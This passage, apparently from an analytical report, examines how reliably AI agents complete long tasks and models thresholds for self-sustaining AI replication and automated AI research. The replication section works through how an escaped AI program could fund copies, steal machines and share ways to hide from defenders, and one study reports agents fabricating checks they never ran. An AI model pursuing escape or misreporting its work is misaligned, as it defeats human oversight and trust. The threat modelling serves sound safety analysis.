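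It matters which explanation is right, because repeated attempts can overcome bad luck but not a missing skill. Under Ord's model, an agent with a four-hour horizon has a 6% chance of completing a 16-hour task. If each failure is bad luck, fifty attempts give it a 96% chance of succeeding at least once. If instead the agent can always do 6% of 16-hour tasks and never the rest, fifty attempts at one of the rest will all fail. A self-copying program could make many attempts on different machines, so a low success rate would be much less reassuring if its failures were due to bad luck.

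Average success on unequal tasks can also rise gradually even if each task goes from "never" to "always" within a model generation or two, as long as different tasks do so at different times. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) lists six public tasks that Claude Opus 4.5 did not always complete. Its successor, Opus 4.6, went from 0% to 100% on one of them and from 0% to 83% on another. Three more rose from between 25% and 50% to between 86% and 100%, and one stayed at zero. These results show that such jumps happen, but not how often, because the tasks all had room to improve and most were optimisation problems, at which Opus 4.6 was unusually good. A few tasks can also change the overall estimate substantially. Leaving out all the public tasks cut Opus 4.6's 50% horizon from about 12 hours to a little over seven.

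*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, an independent reanalysis, tried to measure the differences in difficulty directly using item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates question difficulty and student ability together. It concluded that METR's 80% horizons were roughly ten times too long, because the hard tasks of a given length lower average success more than the easy ones raise it. METR staff replied that their curve already reflects much of this variation, since it is fitted to every attempt at every task. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar statistical model and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for recent AI models. Part of the disagreement seems to come from tasks whose human times are only estimates, since a task can look unusually hard for its length if the estimate is wrong.

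Ord has since given up the constant hazard. Gus Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with the Weibull distribution, a standard tool in the study of survival times, which adds one number, k, to the formula:

S(t) = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

When k is 1, this is Ord's original model, and when k is below 1, the hazard falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found a k below 1 for every AI model, with leading models between about 0.6 and 0.9 and humans at about 0.37. Ord accepted the result in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* in February 2026 and took 0.6 as a typical value of k.

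For the agent with a four-hour horizon, a k of 0.6 raises the chance of completing a 16-hour task from 6% to 20%. But it cuts the 80% horizon from 77 minutes to 36, and the 99% horizon from 3.5 minutes to about 12 seconds. Average success on long tasks also rises more gradually, taking more than seven doublings of the horizon to go from 10% to 90%, instead of four and a half.

Hamilton interprets the falling hazard as a sign that agents overcome problems as they work. Ord pointed out in 2025 that a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with its own constant hazard, would produce the same curve, because the long tasks an agent completes are disproportionately the easy ones. Given the GPT-5 result, this is probably at least part of the explanation. Hamilton may also be right, but METR's data cannot yet separate the two explanations because it records only whether an attempt succeeded, not when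 it went wrong.

It also can't settle what happens at high reliability. Hamilton found that the Weibull curve and METR's logistic curve fit about equally well, but Ord notes that the Weibull curve makes the 99% horizon only a twentieth as long as the logistic curve does. METR estimates that measuring 99% horizons would take about 300 very varied tasks in each band of lengths, while its whole suite has about 230. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, lists as an open question whether any general theory can predict reliability over long tasks.

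### What repair changes

The arithmetic so far treats every mistake as fatal, but an agent may run its program, see an error message and fix the fault. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple model of this. At each step, an agent on the right track makes a mistake with probability q. At each step while a mistake remains uncorrected, the agent repairs it with probability r, or the mistake becomes irreversible with probability b.

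Each mistake eventually meets one fate or the other, so the share that turn fatal is b/(b+r). If mistakes are rare, the effective hazard per step is therefore about

q × b/(b+r)

Suppose q is 0.01 and b is 0.05. Without repair, every mistake is eventually fatal, and the agent has a 50% chance of finishing a 69-step task with no outstanding mistake. If r rises to 0.45, the agent repairs nine mistakes in ten. The effective hazard falls from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, and the task length the agent can finish half the time rises tenfold, to about 690 steps, even though it makes mistakes as often as before. Measured repair rates are lower so far. *When to Intervene?* (2026) found that agents recovered from 55% of their errors on one set of computer tasks and 33% on a set of web tasks.

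A tenfold gain is large, but the formula has no threshold. The horizon is proportional to b + r, so equal increases in r add equal numbers of steps. Going from 0.45 to 0.90 adds about as many as going from 0 to 0.45. The gain looks steeper when measured by the share of mistakes repaired. Going from 0 to 50% doubles the horizon, going from 50% to 90% multiplies it by five, and going from 90% to 99% multiplies it by ten. Even on this measure, there is no threshold below 100%. *AGI both does and doesn't have an infinite time horizon* points out that any lasting chance of an unrecoverable error keeps the horizon finite.

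A true threshold needs something more, such as mistakes that cause other mistakes. For example, an agent might save a wrong figure and then use it in later calculations. Errors can then spread like the neutrons in the previous section's chain reaction. The multiplication factor is the average number of further mistakes that each mistake causes before the agent repairs it, and slightly better repair could bring this factor below one.

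Voting gives another real threshold. One can ask a model many times what to do at each step and take the most common answer. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) proves that this can make a chain of any length as reliable as one likes, provided that the right answer is the likeliest one at every step and the samples are independent. The number of votes needed per step grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. Suppose a model choosing between two answers is right 60% of the time. With one vote per step, its chance of getting 500 steps right in a row is essentially zero, but the theorem guarantees 99% success with about 540 votes per step. If the model is right 49% of the time, more votes make the wrong answer more likely to win.

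So a model's most likely answer abruptly becomes the correct one when accuracy passes 50%, but voting would become practical only gradually as accuracy improves. The same guarantee needs about 54,000 votes per step at 51% accuracy and about 34 at 90%. The method also requires a task that someone can cut into small steps and check before acting. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) takes this approach, breaking a task into the smallest possible pieces and correcting errors as it goes. Voting is much harder to apply to open-ended research, where part of the difficulty is deciding what the steps are.

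There may also be a limit to how much an agent can keep track of. In *World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition*, Song and Cai (2026) gave agents puzzles that required tracking rooms, containers and objects. Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded every time when the puzzle's size was 5, less often at 10, and never at 20 or above. Song and Cai argue that a gradual build-up of errors would have produced a smoother decline, but compounding errors can also produce a sharp drop. If a bigger puzzle lowered accuracy per step from 99.9% to 95% and then to 85%, success over 40 steps would fall from 96% to 13% and then to almost zero.

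Their better evidence is that in 71% to 78% of the failed runs they examined, the agent lost track of the puzzle's state before making its first invalid move, typically two steps earlier. This suggests that memory is the weak spot, whatever the shape of the curve. They also report that stronger models reach the cliff later. But GPT-4o mini, an older and generally weaker model, handled larger puzzles than Claude Haiku 4.5, so general ability may be a poor guide to where such a limit lies.

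### When mistakes cluster

The arithmetic so far assumes that mistakes are independent. Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) argue in *Beyond pass@1* that they are not, because a confused agent tends to stay confused, and that success therefore falls even faster with task length than p^N predicts. The first claim is plausible, but the second is wrong for faultless runs, which become more likely than p^N predicts when mistakes cluster.

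If an agent gets 1% of steps wrong on average and its mistakes are independent, 37% of its runs on a 100-step task will contain no mistakes. Now suppose the mistakes share a cause, such as a misreading of the instructions that affects one run in ten. The agent gets 10% of steps wrong in those runs and none wrong in the others. The average error rate is still 1%, but 90% of runs now contain no mistakes, because the mistakes are concentrated in the remaining 10%. In general, for a given average error rate, errors with a common cause make perfect runs more common.

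This holds even if a confused agent keeps making mistakes, because a run stops being faultless at its first mistake and later ones can't change that. Wang and colleagues note that dependence can also push success below p^N, but this requires the opposite pattern, with mistakes spread more evenly across runs than they would be by chance. If every run contained exactly one mistake in its 100 steps, the average error rate would again be 1%, but no run would be faultless.

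The data in *Beyond pass@1* doesn't show the faster decline either. Khanal and colleagues ran ten openly available models on 396 tasks in four bands of length. One model, Qwen3 30B, succeeded at 76% of short tasks, and they calculated from this that it should succeed at 33% of long ones. It succeeded at only 22%. But their calculation treats the long tasks as four times as long as the short ones. In the study's bands, short tasks take people at most five minutes and long ones take at least thirty, so the long tasks are at least six times as long. That predicts a success rate of 19% or less, which is below the model's actual rate.

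Results on the longest tasks are further from the claim. These tasks take people at least two hours, or 24 times as long as a short task. DeepSeek V3 completed 93% of short tasks, so a constant hazard would predict at most 17% on the longest ones, but the model completed 80%. Human time is only a rough guide to a task's length for an agent, since some document tasks that take a person nearly an hour need only four to eight agent actions. Khanal and colleagues also found that agents failed before finishing the first part of a task more often when the task was long, and took this as direct evidence of correlated errors. The pattern could equally mean that longer tasks have harder first parts.

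Clustering does lower the success rate when a task can tolerate a few mistakes. If the 100-step task tolerates up to three, 98% of runs succeed when mistakes are independent, but still only 90% when they are clustered. An agent that stays confused also repairs fewer of its mistakes, which lowers r in the recovery model and shortens its horizon.

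## Experiments on where long tasks fail and whether agents recover

The length of the tasks an agent can finish depends heavily on what happens after its first mistake. Researchers have studied this by lengthening simple tasks, planting errors in an agent's past work, and reading thousands of runs to find where they went wrong.

### Carrying out a plan

An agent may fail a long task because it lacks knowledge, plans badly, or carries out a good plan badly. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) supplied the plan and the knowledge so that they could measure only how well models carry out a plan. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. On every turn they named a word, and the model had to look up its number, add it to a running total and report the new total.

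They first tested seven openly available models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, with 4 billion to 32 billion parameters, and had them answer without writing out their reasoning first. All but the two smallest got the first turn right almost every time. Even the best, Qwen3 32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. The models were almost perfect when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add two of them. Their mistakes came from having to keep track of the total while doing both.

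Accuracy also fell over successive turns, contrary to the assumption behind p^N. Sinha and colleagues marked a turn as correct if the model added the new number properly to its own previous total, even if that total was wrong, so the decline was not simply due to an early error making every later total wrong.

Accuracy may have fallen because the conversation had become too long for the model to handle, or because the model's past mistakes were leading it to make more. To separate these explanations, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones, chose what share of these would be wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Even with no errors in the history, the smaller models were less accurate than at the start, so length alone did some harm. Their accuracy fell further as the share of errors rose.

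Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. They suggest that a model trained to produce likely continuations of a text will tend to continue a pattern of mistakes. Large models were also affected. DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2 and the largest Qwen3 model, each with more than 200 billion parameters, were almost perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history, but got worse as the share of errors in the history rose. Because the experimenters chose the error rate and kept the task the same, this is good evidence that errors in a model's history cause further errors.

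The result changed with the Qwen3 "thinking" models, which had learned through reinforcement learning (training by reward) to reason in writing before answering. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed steady even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their written reasoning did not refer back to those answers, so they seem to have avoided their old mistakes rather than corrected them. Avoiding mistakes this way works when the model still has everything it needs, but it wouldn't help an agent that has already deleted the wrong file.

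Written reasoning also greatly increased how much a model could do in a single answer. Without it, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not reliably add more than six numbers. Among models that used it, Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120 additions with at least 80% accuracy, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. If errors are independent and the models never repair them, those lengths imply one error in about 540 steps for Gemini, 1,900 for Claude and 9,800 for GPT-5. All three would therefore score above 99.8% on a test of single steps, even though GPT-5 could do 18 times as many additions as Gemini.

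A rising error rate need not contradict Hamilton's finding that the hazard falls as METR's tasks go on. The hazard may fall because METR's tasks are a mix of easy and hard ones, whereas every turn of the adding task is about equally hard.

Self-conditioning may not explain the whole rise, however. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) describes a test that counted only steps with an error-free history. Errors on one of its rules still became more than ten times as frequent after step 200, though this rests on only five late errors on each of two machines. Its results also suggest that runs may split between very good and very bad. Of 20 runs by a model with 32 billion parameters, five failed within 25 steps and six had not failed after 400. If the chance of failure at each step had been constant and low enough for six runs to survive, only one or two should have failed so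 early. An 8-billion-parameter model had only two of its 20 runs at either extreme. The result needs replication, but if it holds, an average failure rate would describe few of the larger model's runs.

### Mistakes in realistic work

The adding task leaves out most of what makes an agent's work difficult. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined 2,518 runs on more realistic tasks, mostly command-line jobs, but also software repairs and some analyses of biological data. Human annotators marked the first mistake in each run, counting only decisions that led the agent away from a solution and were wrong given what it knew at the time.

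After its first mistake, an agent went on to solve the task in 30.5% of runs. In 38.5%, it never noticed the mistake. When it did notice, an error message had usually alerted it. It caught the mistake in only about one run in seven when nothing was visibly broken. Most failures were also hard to spot from the end of the run, since the last step looked correct in 84% of the failed software and command-line runs.

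Mistakes came in bursts. After a correct step, the next was wrong 3% of the time in software repair and 5% of the time on the command line. After a wrong step, those figures rose to 40% and 58%. At those rates, an average burst would last about 1.7 steps in software repair and 2.4 on the command line. At least from one step to the next, this is well short of a runaway chain, in which each mistake leads to one or more others. But a burst can end without the agent having repaired the damage.

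Faulty actions, such as invalid or repeated commands, were the most common errors, making up 45% of the total, but AI judges attributed about two-thirds of them to an earlier error. Mistakes in reasoning or planning came first in 46% of the runs that went wrong. Rahman and colleagues also found that problems built up gradually in about 43% of the failed runs, with no single turning point.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, the source of the earlier recovery formula, reports a smaller analysis with even bleaker results. Wang and colleagues had an AI model annotate 95 failed runs by systems in which several agents work together. Errors typically occurred less than a fifth of the way through a run. The largest group, 42%, were wrong decisions made with adequate information, and another 26% were fabrications, such as reporting a check that no agent had performed. In 68 runs, something in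 the transcript contradicted the error before the run ended, but agents acted on it in only seven, and none of their responses fully removed the error.

That last result is weak evidence of how often agents recover, because the sample contained only failures. A run in which the agents fully repaired their error would probably have succeeded and so been excluded. Rahman and colleagues' figure of 30.5% is a better guide, although they call their recovery results directional because the samples are smaller.

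Lee (2026), in *Capable but Unreliable*, looked for drift differently, using three attempts by each of 22 models at 108 tasks in everyday and professional software. For each task, Lee identified the tools that most successful runs had used and counted a call to any other tool as a deviation. The usual deviation rate was 18.1%, but a call that followed a deviation was 22.7 percentage points more likely to be a deviation too.

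Wang and colleagues say that the inserted errors of Sinha and colleagues support causal claims, as does Lee's comparison of a model's successes with its own failures on the same task. They treat the findings of Rahman and colleagues as observational, since a hard task could cause both the first mistake and the later ones. This seems right about the inserted errors, but a causal reading of Lee's 22.7 points seems too strong. Lee's comparison rules out differences in ability and difficulty between runs, but it did not randomize when an agent deviated. An agent that calls one unusual tool five times in a row produces four repeated deviations, even if using the tool was sensible.

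The timing is ambiguous too. Successful and failed runs used the usual tools to about the same extent for at least the first half, and differed clearly only near the end. Lee takes this as evidence of gradual drift rather than a decisive early mistake. But agents might turn to unusual tools because the run is already failing. The pattern also doesn't rule out an early error, since an agent acting on a false belief can still use the right tool.

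### Where agents break down in different fields

Experiments that lengthen the task itself avoid some of these problems. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, tested GPT-5 mini and Claude 4 Sonnet on websites, operating systems, databases and a simulated robot. They made tasks longer by inserting extra necessary steps or joining several tasks into one, and collected more than 3,100 runs.

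In every field, success fell sharply once tasks passed a certain length, but that length varied. Success on web tasks collapsed after very few additions, and robot tasks became much harder almost at once. Success on operating-system and database tasks fell later. After the collapse, the two models performed much more alike, except on the robot tasks.

Compounding errors alone can produce a sharp fall like this, without any sudden change in the agent. The scale is also uneven, because one added level might mean one or two permission checks in an operating system but two or three filtering operations in a database. The results therefore can't measure how much more robust agents are in one field than in another, but they do show that success on long tasks in one field does not reliably predict success in another. This matters for autonomous replication, which would require an agent to handle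 websites as well as servers.

An AI judge sorted the failures by cause, after agreeing closely with a human annotator on 40 of them. Bad sub-plans, forgotten instructions and limited memory accounted for a substantial share, and became more important as tasks grew longer. Wang, Bai and colleagues infer that better underlying models are unlikely to solve these problems without better planning and memory systems. The experiment can't establish that, because it used two models of similar age and so doesn't show how these failures change from one generation to the next.

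### What helps agents recover

Agents seem to recover best when they can check their results. In the runs Rahman and colleagues studied, software agents overlooked their first mistake 76% of the time but still solved 72% of those tasks. Command-line agents usually noticed the mistake but solved only 19%. Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback from tests, which reveal errors and confirm repairs. This is plausible, though the two groups of tasks may also have differed in difficulty.

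Asking a model to check itself is less dependable. Sinha and colleagues told models to recheck their totals on every turn. This helped the Gemma models early on, but the extra text soon filled their context windows. The Qwen3 thinking models hardly improved, and sometimes made arithmetic errors in the recheck. In their survey, Chen and colleagues also list as an important negative result that self-correction does not reliably improve reasoning without outside information.

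A separate checker can help even if the agent never corrects its mistakes. Rahman and colleagues trained a small model to spot mistakes and used it to choose the best of several complete attempts at each task. Success rose from 81.8% to 90.2% on command-line tasks, but only from 75.6% to 78.0% on software repair tasks. Even the best large general-purpose models found the first mistake in less than a third of failed runs on either kind of task.

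Another approach is to hide old errors from the model. A model lasted longer when Sinha and colleagues showed it only its most recent turns. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) reports a similar benefit from starting afresh. A small coding model reached 75% success over repeated fresh attempts, compared with 69% when it saw its failed program and the feedback on it. The model did as well with a message containing no useful content as it did with the real feedback.

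But a clean history can make an agent perform worse if the error has already had effects outside the conversation. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, stopped agents after they had entered a wrong value in a planning task. They then let GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 continue from 319 such points and measured the share of the next few values it got right. This share was 66% with a truthful note that identified the error and gave the correct value, compared with 51% with an empty note of the same length. Rewriting the history as if the agent had already entered the correct value lowered the share from 50% to 44%.

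In a second experiment, Pakhomov and colleagues varied whether an agent's change to a database had really happened and whether the message the agent received reported success. When the change had not happened, a false report of success cut the share of completed tasks from 45% to 28%. When it had happened, a true report raised the share from 38% to 49%. An agent that always checked the database would have depended much less on the message. Because the experimenters set both conditions, these results are strong evidence about the effects of editing the history, but they don't show how often such mismatches arise in ordinary use.

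Returning to an earlier state can also undo outside effects if someone can restore the outside system. *Lost in Recovery* (2026) reports that agents using desktop computers did better when experimenters returned them to a known good state than when they only reset the computer. Because the experimenters supplied the right state, this shows the value of ideal recovery, not whether agents can return to a good state on their own. Restoring an earlier state also can't fix a plan that was bad from the start. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in only 35 of their 95 failed runs.

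Restarting runs has similar limits. Lee estimates that restarting the runs that had strayed furthest would raise their success rate from 45% to 54%, but has not tested this. The estimate also covers only cases where a model sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails at the same task. Those made up 22.5% of model-task combinations, while in 65% the model failed all three times.

Splitting up the work helps if someone can check each piece before the next one depends on it, as in the million-step task described earlier. Without checks, splitting the work gives errors more places to spread. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment that planted faults in messages between agents. Groups with no chain of command still completed 53% of their tasks, because correct information could reach an agent by another route. Groups that worked in sequence or under a hierarchy completed about 3%.

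Training can also give models practice in recovering from mistakes. *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) describes training models to continue from the opening of a failed attempt, so that they learn to recover from a bad start. Its recovery test uses mathematics problems, where a mistake does no lasting damage. Reinforcement learning may also be why the Qwen3 thinking models resisted self-conditioning, but Sinha and colleagues could not separate its effect from that of dropping the models' earlier reasoning from the conversation, which may have made each turn more independent.

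### Has recovery improved gradually or in steps?

The clearest improvement in these experiments came from training models to reason before answering, which stopped old errors from causing new ones. Making models larger did not do this. The result somewhat supports the idea that a change in method can remove a particular weakness quite suddenly. However, it comes from one artificial task and one family of models, and the experiment compared models with and without reasoning rather than successive generations, which might have shown the weakness fading gradually as reasoning improved.

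The data are not enough to answer the question for recovery in realistic work. The 30.5% recovery rate combines many models that ran in different software and on different tasks. Older results don't provide a baseline either. Wang and colleagues cite a finding that GPT-4's edits to code eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% after a failed edit. That finding covers individual edits, whereas Rahman and colleagues counted whole tasks.

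The database experiment comes closest to a comparison across generations. Pakhomov and colleagues started eight models from the same points, including five OpenAI models from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5.5. For six of the eight, a report of success was clearly more helpful when it was true, while the result for GPT-4o mini was inconclusive. But this difference measures how much a model relies on what it is told. A model could score high because it uses accurate reports well, or low because it checks everything or ignores the reports.

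Success rates on whole tasks do not show whether a model finishes longer tasks because it makes fewer mistakes or because it repairs more of them. The software around the models also changes, and Chen and colleagues report that this software is often a bigger limit than the model on how long a task an agent can complete.

To settle the question, testers would need to plant the same errors in the same tasks for models released over several years, keep the surrounding software fixed, and vary how long an error goes unnoticed. In an earlier test, models took over no more than five steps after a mistake. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) introduces a benchmark in which agents must repair errors long after they occur, often in a different application, which is closer to what a plan lasting weeks would demand.

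## Models of self-sustaining replication and research

The arithmetic so far suggests that agents can finish gradually longer tasks as they make fewer mistakes and recover from them better. Feedback can cause more abrupt change. An escaped program that earns enough to pay for more copies of itself, or an AI system that helps build a better one, might pass the point where the process sustains itself, as in the chain reaction described earlier. Simple models of both cases suggest how sharp this threshold would be and what besides skill determines when a system reaches it.

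### Copies that pay for more copies

Let R be the average number of new copies that each AI copy makes before someone shuts it down or its money runs out. It corresponds to the multiplication factor for neutrons in nuclear physics and the reproduction number in epidemiology. If R is below one, a single escaped copy leads on average to a total of 1/(1 − R) copies, including itself. That is two copies at R = 0.5 and ten at R = 0.9.

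Even when R is above one, a founder may fail before it makes any copies. In the simplest birth-and-death model, every copy makes new ones at the same average rate and faces the same constant risk of shutdown. The chance that a founder's line never dies out is then 1 − 1/R, which is only about 9% at R = 1.1 and 50% at R = 2. The chance of survival therefore rises gradually as R passes one for a single escape, but much more sharply for many. With 50 separate founders, the chance that at least one line survives is zero at R = 1 and about 99% at R = 1.1.

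Growth just above the threshold is also slow. If copies last 20 weeks on average, a population with R = 1.1 doubles about every 2.7 years, which leaves defenders plenty of time. At R = 2 it doubles every 14 weeks.

Defenders could in principle anticipate the threshold, because the average size of an outbreak increases from two copies to ten as R rises from 0.5 to 0.9. But they would need many outbreaks to measure that average, because at R = 0.9 more than half of founders make no copies, while a few lead to dozens.

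R depends on money as well as skill. Suppose a copy earns $300 a week, pays $250 of it in rent for its machine, and survives for 20 weeks. It saves $1,000. If each attempt to set up a new copy costs $500 and half of the attempts work, R is exactly one. These figures are invented, but they show how sensitive R is to each of its parts:

| Change, with everything else as before | R |
|---|---|
| Half of attempts succeed (starting point) | 1.0 |
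| 55% of attempts succeed | 1.1 |
| Earnings rise by 10% | 1.6 |
| Rent rises by 10% | 0.5 |
| Defenders find copies in 10 weeks instead of 20 | 0.5 |

Because the copy earns only slightly more than it spends, a small change in prices affects R more than a similar change in its success at installing itself. A fall in rents could therefore push an existing program over the threshold without any new model. A program that steals its machines pays no rent, so its R would be six, all else equal. But owners would presumably notice sooner, and if they noticed in a little over three weeks, R would be back to one.

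This arithmetic also gives some support to the threshold view, because a modest gain in skill can raise R steeply. A more capable agent would probably earn more, survive longer and fail less often at the same time. If all three improve by 10%, R rises from 1 to about 1.9.

As the copies multiply, those selling the same services would compete and each would earn less. In the improved case, a 12% fall in earnings per copy would bring R back to one. The size of the market determines whether growth stops at a thousand copies or ten million. The model also assumes that each copy survives or fails independently of the others, which is doubtful when they all run the same weights. A defender who learns to recognise one copy may be able to recognise them all, and a copy that finds a way to hide could share the method with the rest.

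So R = 1 is a real threshold, but it doesn't correspond to a fixed level of skill. The replication tests discussed later measure whether agents can perform the steps, which is only one of the things R depends on.

### The share of research that people still do

Research has a different obstacle to runaway growth, which is that the parts AI cannot speed up hold back the rest. The computer architect Gene Amdahl described this problem in 1967 for programs running on several processors. If a share f of the work becomes s times as fast, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

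1/((1 − f) + f/s)

Here f is a share of the time the work took originally. For research, this gives:

| Share that AI speeds up | AI 10 times as fast | AI 100 times as fast | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

Many people who expect gradual progress rely on a related argument, that humans will do the tasks that AI can't yet do. If research consists of 100 tasks, AI might at first do 5 of them and people the other 95, then 15 and 85, and so on. The work speeds up as AI's share grows, but there is no moment at which AI takes over.

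This is a good argument against an abrupt handover of work, but a weaker one against an abrupt change in speed, because equal steps in automation have very unequal effects. If AI does its tasks almost instantly, going from 5 automated tasks out of 100 to 6 makes research about 1% faster, while going from 98 to 99 doubles its speed. If AI is only 100 times as fast as people, automating the hundredth task still doubles the speed, from about 50 times the original to 100.

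How suddenly research speeds up depends on how quickly AI learns to do the last tasks left to people. If the share of work left to people halves every year, research speed doubles every year, which is fast but involves no sudden jump. In a 2023 model of this kind of partial automation, Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, estimated that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of jobs to all of them. The change would be much more abrupt if a single task that AI couldn't do held back research for years before AI mastered it.

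AI has begun to take over AI research, and the change has been quick. According to Anthropic figures cited by Patel (2026) in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Claude models led under 1% of the company's AI research and development in February 2026 and more than 26% in August. The share of work that AI speeds up, f, is certainly larger than the share it leads, because researchers also give AI much of the work on projects they lead themselves. It would therefore be wrong to use 26% as f, which would limit the gain to 1.35 times.

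Amdahl's law also assumes that the mix of work stays fixed. In an example from Kwa, a researcher at METR, half of researchers' time goes on things other than coding, and each piece of research needs fixed amounts of both, so faster coding can at most double output. In a note on researcher uplift, METR (2026) also considers a more flexible rule, called a Cobb-Douglas function, in which extra code can partly make up for a shortage of everything else. If coding takes half of researchers' time, ten times as much code then raises research output about 3.2 times (the square root of ten), even with no improvement in the other half, and more code can keep raising output without limit.

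Which rule is closer to the truth depends on whether researchers can replace the scarce part of their work with more of the plentiful part. Patel gives a reason to think they often can. AI systems have solved a Millennium Prize problem, a famous open problem in mathematics, without showing much ability to ask deep new questions. He argues that persistence and breadth will be even more useful in AI research, where companies care whether a recipe works and have little interest in theory for its own sake. An AI system with mediocre judgement might then succeed by trying many ideas. But testing an idea in AI research, unlike in mathematics, usually requires an experiment that uses computing power.

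### Whether returns diminish too fast

If AI does all the AI research, better software lets the same computers do more of it, by running either more copies of the AI or smarter ones. But each improvement is harder to find than the last. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, by Forethought, a research group that includes Davidson, examines which effect is stronger.

Whether software progress accelerates once AI does the research depends on how many times software quality doubles when total research input doubles, a number usually written r. "Quality" here means how much a given amount of computing power can achieve. Progress accelerates if r is above one, because each doubling of research input then more than doubles software quality. If r is below one, software keeps improving but ever more slowly.

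The reasoning takes two steps. To double software quality, researchers must raise the total input so far by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before. Meanwhile the improved software does research twice as fast. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the previous one. Ten doublings amount to roughly a thousandfold improvement:

| r | Time for each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings, if the first takes one month |
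|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | twice as long | 1,023 months |
| 0.95 | 4% longer | 11.8 months |
| 1.05 | 3% shorter | 8.7 months |
| 2 | 29% shorter | 3.3 months |

In the long run, r = 0.95 never produces runaway growth, while r = 1.05 leads to infinite quality in a finite time, which in practice means that some physical limit must stop the growth first. But the two cases reach the first thousandfold improvement only about three months apart. For someone trying to keep control of such a system, the speed of the first doubling could matter more than whether r is above or below one.

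Partial automation weakens the loop. In the table for Amdahl's law, an AI that does 90% of the work at ten times human speed makes research 5.3 times as fast. Doubling the AI's speed raises this to 6.9 times, a gain of 31%, and the next doubling adds less. When AI does all the work, doubling its speed doubles the speed of research. Automating the work that humans still do therefore affects both the speed of research and whether research can sustain its own acceleration.

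Forethought concludes that r is probably above one. It uses the number of human researchers as a proxy for research effort and finds that AI software has probably been improving faster than that number has grown. If the loop takes hold, the first systems able to fully automate AI development could produce far better ones within months, even without more computing power.

This evidence is hard to interpret because other inputs grew along with the number of researchers. Suppose software quality doubled every year while the number of researchers doubled every two years. Those rates alone suggest r = 2. But suppose the computing power available for experiments also quadrupled every year, and experiments contributed as much to progress as researchers did. Total input then doubled 1.25 times a year, so each doubling of input produced only 0.8 doublings of quality. Doubling the researchers alone,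 with computing power fixed, would produce 0.4. (If better software also reduces the computing power each experiment needs, the figure returns to 0.8.) These growth rates are again invented, but they show that the same record can imply r = 2 or r = 0.4, depending on how much experiments contributed to progress. Forethought itself names fixed computing power as one of two major obstacles to a runaway.

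### Computing power for experiments

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) treats this as a question about substitution. It combines research labour L and computing power K in a standard economic formula:

F = (γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

F is research output, γ is the weight on computing power, and σ measures how easily one input can replace the other. The inputs are substitutes if σ is above one and complements, like a lock and its key, if it is below one. When σ equals one, the formula becomes the Cobb-Douglas function.

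With equal weights and fixed computing power, a hundredfold increase in labour multiplies output by 30 if σ is 2, by ten if it is 1, and by less than two if it is 0.5. The last case is Amdahl's law again, with half of the work impossible to speed up, so no amount of extra labour could more than double the pace of research.

Estimates of σ from AI companies' wages and spending vary widely, partly because what a company pays for something may be a poor guide to what it contributes. Most of the AI researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* expected a bottleneck even with abundant AI labour, naming the time experiments take to run as the main constraint. One said more labour would not bring an enormous speed-up because experiments were already waiting for machines.

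However, researchers with scarce labour may have had little reason to find ways around the queue. With plenty of labour, a company could plan each experiment more carefully, catch bugs before the run starts, stop hopeless runs early and learn more from small tests. These savings could be large, but their size is unknown.

History is also evidence against a very strict bottleneck. For years, AI companies have increased their computing power much faster than their staff. If computing power was the binding constraint a few years ago, when companies had perhaps a hundredth as much, then hiring more researchers should have achieved almost nothing, which is hard to believe. If labour was the constraint then, it should be an even tighter one now, and a large increase in AI labour would speed up research a lot before computing power began to limit it. An intermediate value of σ avoids both conclusions.

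### Cotra's calculation

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) estimated that capabilities at the company were advancing about twice as fast as before. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), a METR researcher who did not work on the assessment, asked how much faster AI must be making Anthropic's researchers if it had really doubled the pace of progress.

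Cotra notes that AI improves because companies train models with more computing power and find better algorithms. If training compute grows no faster than before, doubling the overall pace requires algorithmic progress to more than double. Algorithms must improve 2.5 times as fast if they used to account for two-thirds of progress, and three times as fast if they accounted for half. Cotra widens this range to between two and three times, because METR's estimate is rough and AI may not be responsible for all of the speedup.

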